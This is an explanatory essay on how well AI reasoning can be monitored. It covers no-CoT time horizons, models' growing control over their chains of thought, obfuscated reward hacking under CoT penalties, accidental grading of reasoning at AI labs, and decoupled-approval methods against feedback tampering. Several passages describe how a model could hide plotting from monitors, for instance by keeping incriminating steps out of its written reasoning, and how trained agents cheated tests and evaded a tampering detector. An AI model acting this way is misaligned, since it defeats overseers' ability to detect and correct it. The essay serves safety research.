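*Think Fast* predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model on 37 of the benchmarks and found that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

This estimate is very rough because the tasks had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the curve can't be used to estimate the point where a model fails half the time if it hardly ever fails. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. So the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour.

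A commenter asked what justified this assumption, since the original curve didn't predict such failures. The reply was that GPT-6 Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that a horizon of many hours would be implausible. The result depends on the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of their tasks. Across the combinations the researchers tried, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Leaving out the benchmarks that were too easy, without adding imaginary ones, gave about 9 minutes, which is probably too low.

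GPT-5.5's 3-minute estimate also has a wide interval, from under a minute to about an hour, so the two horizons alone are weak evidence of a jump. The scores on individual benchmarks, all measured without written reasoning, are stronger evidence.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Reasoning about causes | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
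| ARC-AGI-2 (harder abstract puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks that take several dependent steps, where a deeper or better-used network should help. GPT-6 Astra received a different prompt that helped it answer without reasoning, but this seems unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

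Extra tokens can help a model even when they add no information about the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the request raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points. When Lanham's team gave a chat model rows of dots in 2023, its accuracy didn't improve. The numbers don't lengthen the chain of steps, because the model didn't write them and they carry no results back to the first layer. They probably give the model more places to work in parallel, which opaque serial depth doesn't measure. But on one set of questions about scheming, adding ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

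The UK's AISI independently reached a similar estimate. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that AISI estimated the model's horizon on mathematics competition problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is just over three doublings, which would have taken more than two years at the rate Greenblatt found. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that the general improvement in the model's abilities alone would have raised the horizon to between 5 and 9 minutes.

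In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in December on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. They found that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Shorter reasoning, less evidence

On the monitorability tests Guan's team designed, GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor read only the reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more often it was empty or nearly empty. At the medium effort setting, where its reasoning was much shorter than its predecessor's, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

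When the two models wrote equally long reasoning, much of the gap closed. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a health question came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning supported them with what looked like an independent medical case. AISI found the reasoning compressed but generally understandable, with more unclear phrases.

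A monitor that saw only the actions and final answers did better with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In two of the tests, this was because GPT-6 Astra's answers more often mentioned the hint or opinion that had influenced them. In another, GPT-6 Astra was worse at concealing a violation. A monitor that saw everything generally did worse with GPT-6 Astra.

Korbak and his colleagues gave two reasons why a model might reveal its thinking: a tendency to reason in writing and a need to do so on hard tasks. OpenAI thinks both have weakened in GPT-6 Astra. A developer could try to restore the tendency through training, but the need depends on how much the model can do without text, and this ability usually grows as models improve.

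### Control over the written reasoning

Even a model that writes at length might selectively leave things out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented evidence that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. The researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. They tested 13 reasoning models, and the frontier models among them complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

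Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during reinforcement learning. The researchers found this reassuring, since a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't hide information from it either. They cautioned that they didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

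Models soon got better at controlling their chains of thought. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about its reasoning only 1.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 60.9%. GPT-6 Astra could work through a physics problem in alternating capital and lowercase letters. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. In AISI's own test, GPT-6 Astra complied 93% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, though control still fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

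The desk example suggests that a model's control over what it writes depends on how much it can work out without writing. If a model needs the text to work out its answer, it can't fill the text with something else, but it can write anything there once it can answer without it.

However, these tests may not measure the kind of control that matters most. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found that two open models began their reasoning with "Okay" more than 98% of the time, even when that broke the instruction. Blocking the usual opening words raised average compliance from 8% to 25% in one model and from 3% to 23% in the other. Part of the models' apparent inability to comply therefore came from a habit of starting the same way.

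They also compared 12 models on different kinds of instruction. Models that were good at adding material to their reasoning tended to be good at changing its style, but were often worse at leaving things out. Skill at leaving things out sometimes correlated with lower monitorability, while the other skills mostly correlated with higher monitorability. A model's average score across all the instructions could therefore rise without its reasoning becoming less useful to a monitor. This is little reassurance about GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI says its control increased on all eight types of instruction, and the tests include avoiding certain words.

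### How much is due to recurrent depth?

OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to greater capability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company was confident that changes to the architecture weren't the cause. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, also ruled out direct pressure on the written reasoning during training.

*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, which OpenAI believes has done minimal damage so far. The paper also says that capability probably doesn't explain all of the drop in monitorability, which was much larger than earlier trends suggested and which apparently nobody had predicted. In March, more reinforcement learning was associated with less control over the reasoning, but control has since risen while OpenAI has been doing more reinforcement learning. The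 training data may also have changed, since the internet now has many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning. Redwood Research says that the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture having contributed significantly.

GPT-6 Astra differs from its predecessor in many ways, so none of this shows which difference is the cause. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) reports a cleaner test, which changed only the number of loops. It ran Ouro, a family of small open models that normally loop four times, with four, six and eight loops. Each request contained a helpful hint, and a monitor checked whether the reasoning revealed that the model had relied on it.

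The extra loops made a clear difference on three of the eight tasks, and only when the researchers told the models to hide the hint's influence. The table shows scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Neither lower accuracy nor shorter reasoning explained the decline. On one logic puzzle, a model with four loops openly worked towards the user's suggested answer. With six loops it treated the suggestion as a check on its reasoning, and with eight it gave the same answer without mentioning the suggestion.

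Wang and colleagues also compared another small looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to hide the hint, the looped model averaged 78.8%, near the top of the ordinary models' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. So a looped design doesn't necessarily make a model hard to monitor, though these models also differed in their training.

The study partly supports both sides of the dispute. More loops can reduce monitorability, but the largest drop came from a set of only 50 logic problems, and the Ouro models ran more loops than they normally use. The pattern also differs from the main one in GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning became shorter, and is closer to the health test, where the reasoning stayed long enough but the model presented the answer as its own conclusion. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model anywhere near GPT-6 Astra's size.

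If OpenAI is right that capability is the cause, the outlook is worse than if the cause is recurrent depth, because a company can choose not to loop a model's layers but is unlikely to stop making its models more capable.

### Is half an hour enough to plot?

A no-CoT horizon of 30 minutes is an average over very different tasks, so a model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a person could do in half an hour of silent thought. On the benchmarks where GPT-6 Astra's horizon could be measured separately, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen puzzles to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. The horizon for planning an escape could be anywhere in that range or outside it.

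The horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. In the fit that gave a horizon of 19 minutes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about a minute and a half. If a plot needed ten such steps to succeed, and the steps were independent, it would work about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

Ward and colleagues thought GPT-5.5's 3 minutes might be enough for single decisions, such as whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubted it was enough for complex reasoning about gaining power, such as deciding to behave well in training for strategic reasons. They expected 25 minutes to allow much more subversion, but their trend didn't reach that until 2030. GPT-6 Astra may already have reached 25 minutes. On their open-ended questions about strategic scheming, it scored 85% without written reasoning, up from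 36% for GPT-5.5.

Commenters on the GPT-6 Astra estimate disagreed about what it means. One argued that even four minutes is plenty for a model to work out whether to escape and which harmless-looking action would reveal a way out, and that an agent on a long task can do this repeatedly. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are competent, but found the trend extremely worrying.

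A Transformer-based agent can make the same short decision at every token, but because of the Transformer's structure, it can't chain a thousand short decisions into one long piece of reasoning unless some results pass through text, files or another kind of memory. Recurrent designs with shared storage slots would weaken that limit.

What a model writes down while reasoning needn't look suspicious, though. GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, but the company found no sign that it could disguise reasoning it needed to write down. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be largely confined to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can still write down the innocent steps of a harmful plan, just as a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook can still use it for train times.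 He has to keep only the incriminating steps in his head, so the whole plan can be much longer than anything he could work out without notes.

A schemer may not need much fresh reasoning either. Carlsmith's estimate of how much reasoning scheming takes left open what would happen if a model could remember an earlier decision to scheme. Such a model would only have to check occasionally for an opportunity, a short decision of the kind that already fits within a few minutes. The argument that a model can do little plotting in a forward pass therefore still holds for working out a long, original plan from scratch, but it no longer gives much assurance that a model can't recognise a test, choose the less honest of two options or act on an intention it has already formed.

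### Reading the activations instead

If the reasoning never becomes text, a monitor could try to read it in the activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on examples to recognise a pattern such as deception. Before a model had written any reasoning, Ri's team used a probe to predict whether it would refuse a request, so activations can reveal a decision that the text doesn't yet show.

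Predicting a refusal is much easier than detecting a secret plan. Researchers can collect thousands of refusals to train a probe on, but they have few confirmed examples of a model secretly plotting, and a model trained to imitate plotting may represent it differently from one that is really plotting. According to *Rogue AI agents*, probes in AISI's research on deliberate underperformance did well at first but became less accurate on larger models and harder tasks.

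Other methods translate activations into words. One, the logit lens, shows which tokens the model would be most likely to write if it stopped partway through its layers. A fluent translation can still leave out something important, and checking it would require another way of knowing what the model was computing. Redwood does not count text as readable in its measure if developers trained a model to pack as much information as possible about its activations into that text, because the words may no longer mean what they would to a person.

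Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's December study, wrote in a personal comment earlier in 2026 that if a model is aware of having a hidden goal, researchers can usually still find it, for example by examining the model's internals. He warned that later models may be harder cases than today's.

Companies haven't yet shown that these methods can replace reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. It says it won't accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Korbak wrote that monitoring the chain of thought has "no good substitute now".

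## Should the written reasoning be graded too?

Many researchers who study monitoring now advise against having the judge rate a model's reasoning along with its answer, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever looks good. The argument for rating it is that reasoning can reveal misconduct that the model's answers and actions don't, and many safety researchers favoured doing so before reasoning models existed.

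### Marking each step

Grading only the answer rewards a lucky solution as much as a sound one. Suppose a model is asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It correctly finds the first remainder, 147, but then writes that dividing 462 by 147 leaves 42, when the true remainder is 21. Dividing 147 by 42 leaves 21, and 21 divides 42, so the model answers 21, which happens to be right. A judge who marks each step would reject the faulty division, but one who sees only the answer gives full marks, and training then makes that error more likely.

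In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school mathematics problems. Both produced about the same share of correct answers, and marking only the answers took less work. But some solutions reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Their best system did this in 3.4% of its correctly answered solutions, compared with 14.0% for the previous best. To get the error rate this low, they needed either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it.

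A larger study followed in 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, which used competition mathematics. People marked about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these marks, and scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

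Ten steps at 98% each multiply to a score of 82%. If one of them drops to 30%, the score falls to 25%, so a single bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

A second reward model learned only from whether final answers were right. Each reward model then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The one trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the gap widened as the number of candidates grew, so the model trained on steps was evidently less likely to give its top score to a wrong solution when it had many to choose from.

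OpenAI thought grading the steps was safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding the answer may reinforce a bad process. It also expected grading the steps to make the reasoning easier to follow. Safer methods often reduce performance, which discourages companies from using them, so it was encouraging that this one improved it. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

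The study had another limitation, which has become more important since. It used the reward models to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The results therefore show that grading individual steps produces a better reward model, but they don't show what a model learns to write when it is rewarded for its steps.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on it

DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, published in January 2025, lists reward models that grade individual reasoning steps among the methods the team tried without success. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step. It is also hard to decide whether a step is right, because models graded steps unreliably and people couldn't grade enough of them. A model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. For mathematics and coding,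 the team relied on automatic checks of the result.

A judge's mistakes matter more when the reasoning is long. If a judge misgrades 1% of steps, independently of each other, about 40% of 50-step solutions will contain at least one misgraded step (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

DeepSeek did grade some aspects of R1's reasoning. R1 tended to mix languages, so the team rewarded it for keeping to one. In the last stage of training, they also checked both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content. By Kaufmann and colleagues' test, the language reward is fairly harmless, since a model can describe its cheating in any language. The check for harmful content is riskier because the model could lose reward for honestly describing a bad plan.

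### Penalising bad thoughts

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them without stopping the bad behaviour (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

A simple example shows why. Suppose a model solves 60% of its coding tasks honestly, while cheating always passes the tests. A monitor reads the reasoning, catches 95% of the cheating that the model announces there, and subtracts 1 from the reward each time. The average rewards are then:

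| Strategy | Reward without the monitor | Reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cheating, announced in the reasoning | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cheating, not announced | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the model seldom cheats without announcing it in its reasoning, training will at first mostly replace announced cheating with honest work, and the penalty will seem successful. But silent cheating still gets more reward than honest work, so further training makes it more common, and it may eventually become the model's usual behavior.

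Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) later found this pattern in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, which trained small Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes. In the coding task, the model could see the two tests that decided its reward, so it could write code that passed only those. In the mathematics task, the questions were very hard, but any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, the language of a proof checker, and earned its reward if the result compiled, even if it was trivial. The researchers made the loopholes in the coding and mathematics tasks easier to find, with examples of cheating in one and hints in the other.

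The monitor read the request and the reasoning but not the output. When the coding model also earned reward for reasoning that the monitor judged honest, it cheated less for about the first 400 training steps. Then it learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. In the other two tasks, this reward slowed the spread of cheating but made the reasoning more misleading.

In those two tasks, though, the reasoning had become misleading even when only the output earned a reward. The models wrote what looked like real working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. Yan and Hewitt found much the same with other models. So leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't always prevent it from becoming misleading, although in these experiments grading it with a monitor made the problem worse.

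A KL penalty can also put pressure on the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which adding one led a model to cheat while claiming in its reasoning to be solving the task. This may be because the penalty discourages differences from the original model in the reasoning as well as the answer. The original model mostly reasoned about solving problems properly, so the trained model can reduce the penalty by keeping that reasoning and changing only what comes after it. Under the formula for ideal training, a model would cheat after innocent reasoning only if the original model's rare cheating also followed such reasoning, but real training may not reach that ideal.

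### Grading by accident

A developer that decides not to grade the reasoning still has to hide it from every judge it uses in training. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic failed to do this at least twice. Before the error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning, a separate error exposed less than 0.01% of the training samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Judges also saw the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

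Redwood considered Anthropic's processes inadequate, partly because the larger error would have been easy to find. If 8% of the inputs to the reward function contain reasoning, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To find that one, a developer could take finished attempts, change only the reasoning, and have software check whether the reward changes. Redwood guessed that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error in the Claude 4.6 models, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable safeguard before Mythos.

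Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models reveal considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main reason. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer itself and doesn't seem to distinguish sharply between thinking and answering. Training that makes its answers look good may therefore also affect its reasoning.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built an automatic detector for such errors, ran it on past training, and found that some of its graders had seen the reasoning too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account.

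To check whether seeing the reasoning had changed the grader's scores, OpenAI compared them with scores from a grader that hadn't seen it. The difference was about as large as that between two graders that hadn't seen the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. OpenAI also found that its usual measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In other experiments, OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose. Nearly all of these experiments graded more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. The grading didn't change the features OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

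Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the accident probably had little effect, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had. His remaining concern comes from how much training these models receive. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of scores. He guessed that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. One percent of 1.5% of that is 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly such training damages monitorability.

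He also described a kind of damage that OpenAI's checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn not to mention it, while its monitorability score stayed the same. He put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of bad aims like this at perhaps 3%. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but researchers would have lost a warning about its aims, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

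Readers can't rule this out without trusting OpenAI. The reviewer found the company's account very reasonable if he assumed the best about what it left out, and not at all convincing if he assumed the worst. He also argued that activists shouldn't focus too much on stopping developers from grading reasoning, because training on earlier models' outputs and the spillover from rewarding answers could easily matter more than these accidents did.

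### Where the developers stand

OpenAI has the clearest stated policy, which is not to reward or penalize the reasoning directly during reinforcement learning. The policy still allows earlier training on chosen examples of reasoning, as in deliberative alignment.

Anthropic treats the recent exposures of reasoning to the reward function as errors, which implies it means to keep the two apart. But when it disclosed the Mythos error, it didn't rely much on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe. Redwood says preserving readable reasoning was therefore not a top priority for Anthropic, and that the company probably takes more care with the measures it does rely on.

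Google's public position is more about monitoring and access. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors. But Google found the model's reasoning legible, informative and free of spontaneous attempts to obscure it. Google may show the raw text to outside assessors when a particular check justifies doing so. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind have called for more scrutiny of training that could encourage opaque reasoning.

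### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues tried to find a reward that would make reasoning more revealing. Let Y stand for what the monitor wants to know, such as whether an output cheats. They proved that an ideal monitor that reads the reasoning C as well as the request Q can be more accurate than one that reads only the request by at most

√( 2 × I(Y; C | Q) )

Here the mutual information I(Y; C | Q) measures how much the reasoning reveals about Y beyond what the request reveals. If it is 0.02, for example, reading the reasoning can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, and a real monitor may gain much less.

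During training, developers usually don't know which outputs cheat, or they could simply penalise those. The researchers therefore reward reasoning for being informative about the output as a whole. The model makes 16 attempts at each request, and the bonus for an attempt with reasoning c and output o is based on

ln π(o | q, c) − ln( average of π(o | q, cₖ) over the 16 attempts )

Suppose an attempt produces a cheating script that had an 80% probability given the reasoning before it, but only 20% on average given the reasoning from all 16 attempts. The result is the natural log of the ratio, ln 4, or about 1.4. If the script was equally likely after any of the 16 pieces of reasoning, the result is zero. The researchers adjust the result for output length and cap the bonus.

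This can make silent cheating less attractive than honest work. In the example with the monitor, a bonus of 0.5 for informative reasoning would raise the reward for honest work from 0.60 to 1.10, while the reward for silent cheating would stay at 1.00. Announced cheating would also earn the bonus, but the monitor would still remove most of its reward.

Anwar and colleagues added the bonus while still rewarding reasoning that the monitor judged honest. The coding model stopped cheating, and the mathematics model never started. The model that translated statements into Lean cheated less but didn't stop. A separate language model also scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, which is how completely it explains how the model reached its answer.

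| Task | Reward for the output only | With the monitor's reward | With the monitor's reward and the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Translation into Lean | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

In mathematics, the monitor's reward alone raised the coverage score almost as much, but it also made the reasoning more misleading. Reasoning that looks complete can therefore still be dishonest.

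The bonus is also a grade for the reasoning, so it creates its own pressures. It uses the model's probabilities, so a private code would earn as much as plain English if the model could use it. The bonus also covers everything about the output, so reasoning that settles a script's variable names and layout would earn part of the bonus without mentioning that the script only recognises the tests.

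The model could also copy its answer into the reasoning. The researchers found no sign of this in the three main tasks, so they tried to encourage it. They trained gpt-oss-120b on difficult science questions and, in one version, told it that the grader rewarded reasoning from which the answer was predictable. The share of its reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A language model classified only about 1% of cases as deliberate attempts to game the grader, and the researchers concluded that gaming made no meaningful difference to the information measure, although the measure was about a quarter higher with that prompt.

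The bonus may also reduce accuracy. With an ordinary prompt, gpt-oss-120b answered 81.6% of the science questions correctly after training with the bonus and 91.4% without it. One possible reason is that the bonus is close to zero when all 16 attempts give the same answer, so it rewards the model least on questions it reliably gets right. But the models whose prompts described the grader reached at least 90%, so the loss may be avoidable.

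Yan and Hewitt's method of describing the reward in the prompt doesn't grade the reasoning directly, but it trains the model to mention what the reward favours. Both methods need tests on much larger models, because their reasoning may be harder to influence or they may be better at gaming the measure.

### One model reasons, another answers

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that one model should do the reasoning and a second model, with its own parameters, should read it and write the answer. A third model could reword the reasoning before the second reads it, to break up any code hidden in the choice of words. Training for politeness, tact and good presentation would then apply mainly to the model that writes the answer, so the reasoning model could be blunt.

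In symbols, the reasoner R produces c and the writer W produces o:

π(c, o | q) = π_R(c | q) × π_W(o | q, c)

The reasoner and the writer share no parameters, so training the writer to phrase answers differently can't directly change the reasoning. But if the reasoner also learns from the reward on the answer, training still pushes it to write whatever leads the writer to a highly rated answer.

If the reasoner mentions that the script fails when there is a space after a comma, the writer can either tell the user or conceal it. If the writer passes on every defect the reasoner mentions, and the judge gives lower ratings to answers that admit defects, training teaches the reasoner not to mention them. If the writer conceals the defects, the reasoner can mention them without lowering the rating. With a flawed judge like this, the reasoning stays candid most easily when the writer misleads the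 user, which would be acceptable only if someone reliably reads the reasoning and acts on it. Developers could reduce the problem by keeping the reasoner fixed while they train the writer on people's ratings. But the reasoner would still need some training of its own, and a reward for passing flawed tests could still favour cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention.

Baker and colleagues suggest a more modest arrangement in which one model reasons and answers as usual, and a second model writes the summary of the reasoning that users see. Developers then don't have to make the original reasoning fit to publish. But some pressure on the reasoning returns if users choose between responses after reading the summaries and developers train the model on those choices.

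They also suggest grading only part of the reasoning, which might keep some of the benefits of marking steps. But the same model would write both parts, so a habit of looking good in the graded part could spread to the ungraded part.

### Publishing how monitorable a model is

Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly publish five kinds of information. They compared this list with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and gave all three companies the same marks.

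| Information | What it would tell outsiders | Disclosed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture | Whether the model still has to reason in text | Partly |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning | Partly |
| Faithfulness | Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer | Partly |
| Detection | How much harmful behaviour monitors miss | Partly |
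| Uplift | How much the reasoning helps a monitor | Fully |

The companies use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. Davies and Bearman want approved outsiders, such as evaluators working inside the companies, to see the raw reasoning and check the figures. Several developers have already given METR access to the raw reasoning of their internal models.

The list doesn't include whether the developer trained on the reasoning. Davies and Bearman rated 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on five criteria. They gave disclosure of training pressure on the reasoning the top mark for how much it would reveal but the bottom mark for how well outsiders could verify it. It scored 12 out of 25 in total, compared with 22 for access to the reasoning. These marks are the researchers' own judgment, though they consulted about ten experts. The accidental grading at Anthropic and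 OpenAI illustrates the difficulty of verification, because the public learned of it from the companies.

Other proposals overlap with this one. Greenblatt and two colleagues want companies to report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, and to publish a policy on architectures that could make monitoring harder. Shah and Dragan would require any developer that moves away from written reasoning to show that its model is no harder to monitor.

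Publishing a score doesn't by itself put pressure on the reasoning, but a developer might train models to improve the score or choose among models by it. Baker and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own work. They used their monitor to find loopholes in training tasks and fixed those it flagged, but any cheating the monitor missed could then spread. They had found no evidence of this. A legibility score would be especially easy to raise without making a model more honest. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, legibility stayed above 3.9 out of 4 even when the reasoning misled the monitor.

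Disclosing a bad result also doesn't oblige a company to act on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its earlier models, and released it anyway.

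## Can each step be approved without rewarding its results?

Process supervision can also work without judging the reasoning text. A judge approves each action based on how sensible it looks beforehand, and the action's later results earn no reward. Christiano proposed this in 2014 as approval-directed AI, and researchers have since turned the idea into training methods and tested them.

### Foresight and hindsight

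*The spectrum*, part of Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun's essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (2022) for the research organisation Ought, uses a business adviser to explain the difference between supervising process and supervising outcomes. A company could train the adviser on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. Or it could train the adviser to recommend what a supervisor thinks is good in foresight after using AI tools to examine the options.

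People rely on foresight whenever they can't run many trials. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. Ought gives two reasons for training AI in a similar way. For some important tasks, such as predicting a vaccine's effects over decades, results come too late to learn from. And an AI trained on results will eventually have a reason to manipulate how people measure them.

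For this to work, someone has to divide a long task into short steps that make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help you, for example, you might search for studies, discard those that aren't randomised trials, and combine the rest. A supervisor can check whether a study is a randomised trial without knowing whether the final advice will turn out well.

### Asking about one action and taking another

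Approval is less useful if the AI can interfere with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built to study this problem. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. In one task, the agent collects apples. Most are worth 1 point, but a large one behind a locked door is worth 10.

In the same year, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a remedy. In each situation s, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second, k, and it learns only from the answer about k. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true rating and c whatever the agent adds to it by pushing the blocks. The average update is then

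E[ (δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s) ] + E[c] × E[ ∇log π(k | s) ]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so any rise in one is offset by falls in others. The interference therefore cancels out on average. Pushing a block still raises a rating, but the rating is for whichever action the agent happened to ask about, so training doesn't favour pushing blocks.

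| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from rating each action without counting later rewards. Agents trained that way tampered with the blocks if they came across them on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. The penalty failed even though the detector had caught all of an earlier agent's tampering. The new agent learned to get past the detector by moving each block a little at a time.

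The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so its approval was much more reliable than a person's would be. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the rating of every action equally. It doesn't cover an action that raises only its own rating, such as when an agent persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the idea to language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval: training looks only one step ahead, while the judge who approves the step thinks about the long term. Let Rᵢ be the reward for step i, including the judge's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses step i to maximise the average value of

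Rᵢ + γRᵢ₊₁ + γ²Rᵢ₊₂ + …

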